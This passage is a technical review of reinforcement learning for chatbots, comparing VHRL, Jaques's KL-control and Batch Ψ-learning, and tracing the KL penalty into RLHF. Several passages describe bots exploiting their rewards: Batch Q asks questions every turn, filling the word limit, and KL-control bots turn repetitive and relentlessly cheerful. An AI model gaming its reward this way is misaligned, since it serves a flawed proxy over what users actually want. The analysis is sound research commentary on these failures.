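VHRL also had the longest chats of the six bots, averaging 12.84 exchanges against 10.94 for VHRED. Saleh and colleagues suggest that its users were more interested and engaged. The platform's first study gives this some support. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the 100 best-rated conversations with the 100 worst-rated, and found that people talked for longer and used more words in the better-rated ones. They also found that many people left after expressing negative sentiment.

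But that comparison is between conversations, while the VHRL paper compares bots, and chat length is a very poor measure for that. The REINFORCE bot that repeated one question had the lowest total of the ten single-reward bots and the longest chats, at 12.98 exchanges. The VHRL bot trained against repetition had the second-highest total and the shortest chats. Across the ten bots, the correlation between printed total and chat length is −0.56. Without the repeated-question bot, it is −0.08, practically no relationship. In the six-bot study, VHRED had the shortest chats and the second-highest total.

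A bot that keeps asking questions may keep people typing even when they aren't enjoying the chat. Some workers may also have carried on to see whether the bot would say anything else. The combined reward also favoured questions, so VHRL's longer chats could have the same cause. Chat length also depends on how the study is set up, since conversations in the platform's first study averaged only 5.43 turns. VHRL's two extra exchanges are therefore poor evidence that people liked it more.

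### The Transformer comparison

Before any reinforcement learning, VHRED already led the Transformer by 1.91 points. That is about nine tenths of VHRL's 2.13-point lead, the result most likely to impress a present-day reader. VHRL's lead therefore mostly reflects the difference between two pretrained models rather than the effect of VHRL itself.

Saleh and colleagues attribute this to architecture. VHRED is built around conversational turns, whereas the Transformer's input indicated a change of speaker only with a marker at the end of each utterance. They also cite work finding that Transformers responded less to conversation history than recurrent models did, and they observed their own Transformer repeating itself and producing monologues.

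That may be right for models of this size. The researchers gave the Transformer about the same capacity as VHRED and trained it on the same Reddit conversations. This is a fair way to compare two designs at small scale, but Transformers became dominant because they keep improving with far more parameters and text, which this comparison could not show. Saleh and colleagues observed the faults of one small model. Today's Transformers are larger, trained on more varied text, and further trained on human preferences.

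The comparison was already dated when the paper appeared. In January 2020, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google presented Meena, a chatbot built on a variant of the Transformer, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. They trained the 2.6-billion-parameter model on public social media conversations to predict the next token, without reinforcement learning.

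## Comparison with Jaques's KL-control work

The lowest-rated bot in the six-bot study used Batch Ψ-learning, which Natasha Jaques had developed in 2019 with many of the same colleagues. It is a form of KL-control, which is reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a pretrained model's probabilities. In both VHRL and KL-control, training on a reward can produce degenerate text that scores well, but the two methods use different safeguards against this.

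### From melodies to chatbots

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) first applied KL-control to pretrained sequence models in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next note of a melody, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory. During this second stage, they penalised the network for departing from the note probabilities given by a frozen copy of the original. Listeners found the new melodies significantly more pleasing than the original network's. The researchers also applied the method to molecules encoded as text, where it produced more valid molecules and better scores for drug-likeness.

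Jaques explained the motive in a 2023 interview on the podcast Talk RL. A network that only imitates known molecules doesn't produce the properties a chemist wants. A network trained only to make molecules easy to synthesise produces long chains of carbon, which are useless as drugs. The method uses both the data and the reward because neither is enough on its own.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained on 14,232 recorded pairs of user message and bot reply, from people's chats with more than 40 models. Learning from a fixed set of recordings is called offline reinforcement learning. It lets researchers test a bot before anyone talks to it and compute new rewards on old chats. Several of the paper's rewards were based on the user's messages, including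 their cheerfulness, the number of words typed and laughter, measured by counting "ha"s.

The published version, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), used 45,179 pairs and a revised set of rewards. The researchers computed 30 candidate measures and kept those that were higher for replies users had upvoted. Conversation length was not higher for upvoted replies, which is another reason to doubt the VHRL paper's use of chat length as a sign of engagement.

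### What the penalty costs

All three papers maximise the same quantity:

L(q) = E_q[r(τ)] / c − D_KL[q(τ) ‖ p(τ)]

Here τ is a sequence of words, r(τ) is its reward, p(τ) is its probability under the pretrained model and q(τ) is its probability under the model in training. A larger constant c gives the reward less weight relative to the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(q(τ)/p(τ)) over text that the model in training writes.

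Suppose the pretrained model gives some reply a probability of 0.01 and training raises this to 0.5. The penalty for giving that reply is then ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. The other replies have become less likely, so the penalty for each of them is negative, about −0.7, and the average penalty is about 1.6.

The best policy under the KL-control objective is q(τ) ∝ p(τ)·exp(r(τ)/c), where p is the pretrained model's distribution. If a reply has probability 0.01 under p and is the only one rewarded, its probability under q rises to 0.5 when r/c is ln 99, about 4.6, and to 0.99 when r/c is twice that. If the pretrained model considers a garbled sentence a million times less likely than a sensible one, the two become equally likely under q only when r/c is about 13.8 higher for the garbled sentence.

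The KL penalty is useful here because it would barely hinder training against toxicity but would strongly discourage a bot from asking the same unusual question in every turn. VHRED swore in 1.5% of its replies, and removing all of them while scaling up the rest would add a penalty of only −ln 0.985, or 0.015 per reply. Always giving a reply that the pretrained model gives once in 10,000 times would add a penalty of 9.2 per reply.

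During training, the penalty adds two terms, ln p(a | s) − ln π(a | s), to the reward for each word. The first favours words that are likely under the pretrained model in that context, and the second favours spreading probability over several words. *Sequence Tutor* also tested the first term alone, but the best policy then always picks the top-scoring option, which makes the text monotonous.

### Why learning from recordings needs it

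Where VHRL uses REINFORCE, Jaques's dialog work uses Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of choosing word a in conversation s. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next word. With 20,000 words to choose from and a limited set of recordings, many of these estimates are guesses, and the maximum tends to select whichever guess is too high. A bot that could try the word would discover the mistake. A bot learning from recordings can't, so the error spreads to earlier words.

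The KL penalty steers the bot away from words that the pretrained model finds implausible, which are also the ones the recordings are least likely to cover. Ψ-learning goes further and replaces the hard maximum with a smoother function:

Ψ(s, a) = r/c + ln p(a | s) + γ ln Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all possible next words. Because every next word contributes, one inflated estimate does less damage. The researchers also computed each estimate of future reward several times, switching off different random parts of the network, and kept the lowest result.

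Jaques and colleagues found that Batch Q, the baseline without the KL penalty, asked a question in every turn and filled the 30-word limit each time, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Its divergence from the pretrained model grew quickly and kept growing. The KL-control bots wrote plausible sentences and became polite and cheerful.

Human ratings showed the same result. Each total below is the sum of five ratings on a 1-to-7 scale, the four from the VHRL study plus empathy. The 2020 study had 80 raters, and its 95% intervals assume 40 ratings per bot.

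| Bot | 2019 total | 2020 total |
|---|---|---|
| VHRED (no reinforcement learning) | not given | 16.03 ± 1.93 |
| KL-control Q | 13.98 | 12.18 ± 1.59 |
| KL-control Ψ | 14.67 | 11.30 ± 1.63 |
| DBCQ | 10.58 | 10.17 ± 1.29 |
| Batch Q, lowest of several estimates | 11.07 | 9.38 ± 1.31 |
| Batch Q | 11.91 | 8.70 ± 0.97 |

The 2019 total for Batch Q looks like a misprint, since its five ratings add up to 10.92. With either total, both KL-control bots beat every other reinforcement learning bot in both studies. DBCQ, an adaptation of an existing offline method, samples candidate words from the pretrained model and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Its fluency rating in 2020 was 1.49, the lowest of all, because sampling from the pretrained model wasn't enough when the value estimates were unreliable.

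The 2020 study is also clear evidence that people found the bot worse after the training. VHRED scored 3.85 points higher than KL-control Q, a slightly larger gap than the one between KL-control Q and Batch Q, and the intervals don't overlap in either comparison. KL-control Q fell furthest behind VHRED in diversity, where it scored 2.65 and VHRED scored 4.05. Jaques and colleagues measured more repetition in the trained bots and suspected that, with so little data, the bots had settled on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards.

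The KL penalty is poorly suited to preventing this. A cheerful stock phrase is fairly likely to begin with, so the penalty for making it common is small. Raising its probability from 5% to 50% adds only ln 10, or 2.3, each time the bot uses it. The researchers did better by targeting repetition directly. A KL-control bot trained only to avoid repeating itself scored 15.48, close to VHRED. The bot trained on sentence similarity scored 12.85, second-lowest of the eight single-reward bots. Both results fit the VHRL ratings, in which the repetition reward did well and the similarity reward did badly.

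### VHRL's defences

The published VHRL loss has no term that penalizes departure from the pretrained model. The KL constraint that Saleh and colleagues mention comes from VHRED's pretraining. VHRL relies instead on reply-level control, a mixture of rewards, and short self-play conversations.

VHRL trains the decoder too, so nothing in the loss prevents the wording from drifting. Reply-level control could keep the language natural if the decoder were fixed, because changing z would then only select among replies the decoder can already produce.

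None of VHRL's five rewards measures grammar, so a garbled question could score well on most of them if it was cheerful and didn't repeat words. Batch Q's 2019 reward also combined several measures (sentiment, conversation length, laughter, similarity and questions), but the model still exploited the question reward. Errors from offline learning made that collapse more likely, so it doesn't prove that VHRL's mixture would fail.

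Self-play is probably the most important difference. A REINFORCE bot is scored on what it writes, so it isn't trained on overestimated rewards for text it has never tried. Short training with small steps also keeps the bot fairly close to its starting point without an explicit penalty. Raters in the six-bot study found word-level REINFORCE almost as fluent as the untuned VHRED, so there was no sign of the gibberish that Batch Q produced. But Saleh, Jaques and colleagues didn't report how far any of their bots had moved from the pretrained model, so it's unclear what longer training would have done.

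The two approaches are compatible. VHRL could charge the decoder for unlikely words and the manager for moving its distribution of z. For normal distributions with the same variance Σ, the manager's penalty would be

½ (μ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − μ₀),

where μ₀ is the mean that the pretrained model would have chosen.

VHRL scored 14.49 to Batch Ψ-learning's 11.17, but this doesn't show that a KL penalty is unnecessary, because the methods differ in other ways, any of which could explain the gap. Batch Ψ-learning learned from recordings of people talking to other bots, while VHRL learned from its own new conversations. Batch Ψ-learning also estimates future rewards, while VHRL adjusts probabilities directly.

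Like Batch Ψ, the REINFORCE bot acts on words alone, but it learns from self-play without a KL penalty. It scored 13.84, which closes about four fifths of the gap between Batch Ψ and VHRL, so most of VHRL's lead has little to do with hierarchy. The obvious experiment would have been to train both VHRL and REINFORCE in self-play with and without the KL penalty, which would have needed only two more bots.

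### The comparison by outside researchers

In 2022, Chow and colleagues at Google Research compared VHRL, KL-control and REINFORCE while testing their own method, which chooses among replies from several specialised models. They rebuilt all three as Transformers. Each bot then talked for at most five turns with DialoGPT, a language model standing in for the user. A classifier scored the simulated user's sentiment from −1 to 1. They also used DialoGPT to compute the perplexity of the bot's final reply, a measure of how unnatural it was (lower is better).

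| Training data | Method | User sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | VHRL | 0.05 ± 0.11 | 135 ± 56 |
| Reddit | KL-control | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 109 ± 68 |
| Reddit | REINFORCE | −0.26 ± 0.12 | 169 ± 75 |
| Film dialog | VHRL | −0.07 ± 0.13 | 160 ± 60 |
| Film dialog | KL-control | −0.09 ± 0.06 | 145 ± 56 |
| Film dialog | REINFORCE | −0.35 ± 0.19 | 200 ± 64 |

The spreads are standard deviations over 100 test conversations, so the averages are more precise than they look. For the Reddit-trained models, the standard error of the difference in sentiment between VHRL and KL-control is

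√(0.11² + 0.09²) / √100 ≈ 0.014.

VHRL's lead of 0.02 is about 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a difference. KL-control's advantage in perplexity is about three standard errors on Reddit and just under two on film dialog. These calculations ignore variation between training runs, which could be larger.

Both methods clearly beat REINFORCE on sentiment, by about 0.3 on each dataset. This supports VHRL over plain word-level training better than the original human ratings did, though this evidence comes from a simulated user. None of these results favours VHRL over KL-control. KL-control has lower perplexity, as expected of a method that explicitly rewards likely text, although bland replies also get low perplexity.

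The best versions of Chow and colleagues' method scored higher than all three, reaching 0.12 on Reddit and 0.17 on film dialog. But they were proposing a rival method and had less reason to tune the older ones. They also trained the older methods on a mixture of user satisfaction and bot behaviour, while their own conversation manager could be trained mainly for user satisfaction. This makes their higher scores less impressive, but it shouldn't much affect the comparison between VHRL and KL-control, since both had the same disadvantage.

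### KL-control in language models

KL-control became far more influential than VHRL. In September 2019, two months after the *Way Off-Policy* preprint, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI released *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used people's explicit judgments to improve a language model's summaries and continuations of text, with a KL penalty that kept the model close to its original version. This approach became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

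On Talk RL, Jaques said that her 2019 work and OpenAI's both used the penalty but got their rewards differently. OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict which of two outputs people would prefer, and could then apply it to any new output. Her work had no such model and learned only from rewards attached to recorded replies. She thought the reward model was probably why OpenAI's approach scaled well.

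She also said her bot had over-exploited its reward despite the penalty. It became repetitive and relentlessly cheerful, and she joked that it was "the most Canadian dialogue agent you could train." She suspected that something similar happens when RLHF goes on too long, because a reward model is an imperfect guide to what people like.

Jaques still favoured learning from signals that users give without trying, such as their mood or their edits to a reply. She said training on these signals had worked better than training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The 2019 ratings support her claim, with 15.40 for the bot trained on user sentiment and 13.00 for the one trained on votes. But in the larger 2020 dataset, their totals were practically tied, at 14.40 and 14.53 respectively.

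In discussing credit assignment, Jaques said that the rewards for whole conversations in her earlier work, such as rewards for conversation length, were very difficult to optimise. InstructGPT, ChatGPT's immediate predecessor, avoided this problem by scoring one reply at a time and giving every word in it the same reward. This is close to the worker's half of the VHRL loss, but with a KL penalty and no manager.

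The KL penalty is most useful when the reward is unreliable, as with sentiment or predicted human approval, which a model can raise without giving better answers. When a program can check the answer, the reward is harder to exploit, so there is more reason to let the model change. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty for this kind of training in *DAPO*, a system for mathematical reasoning, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started.
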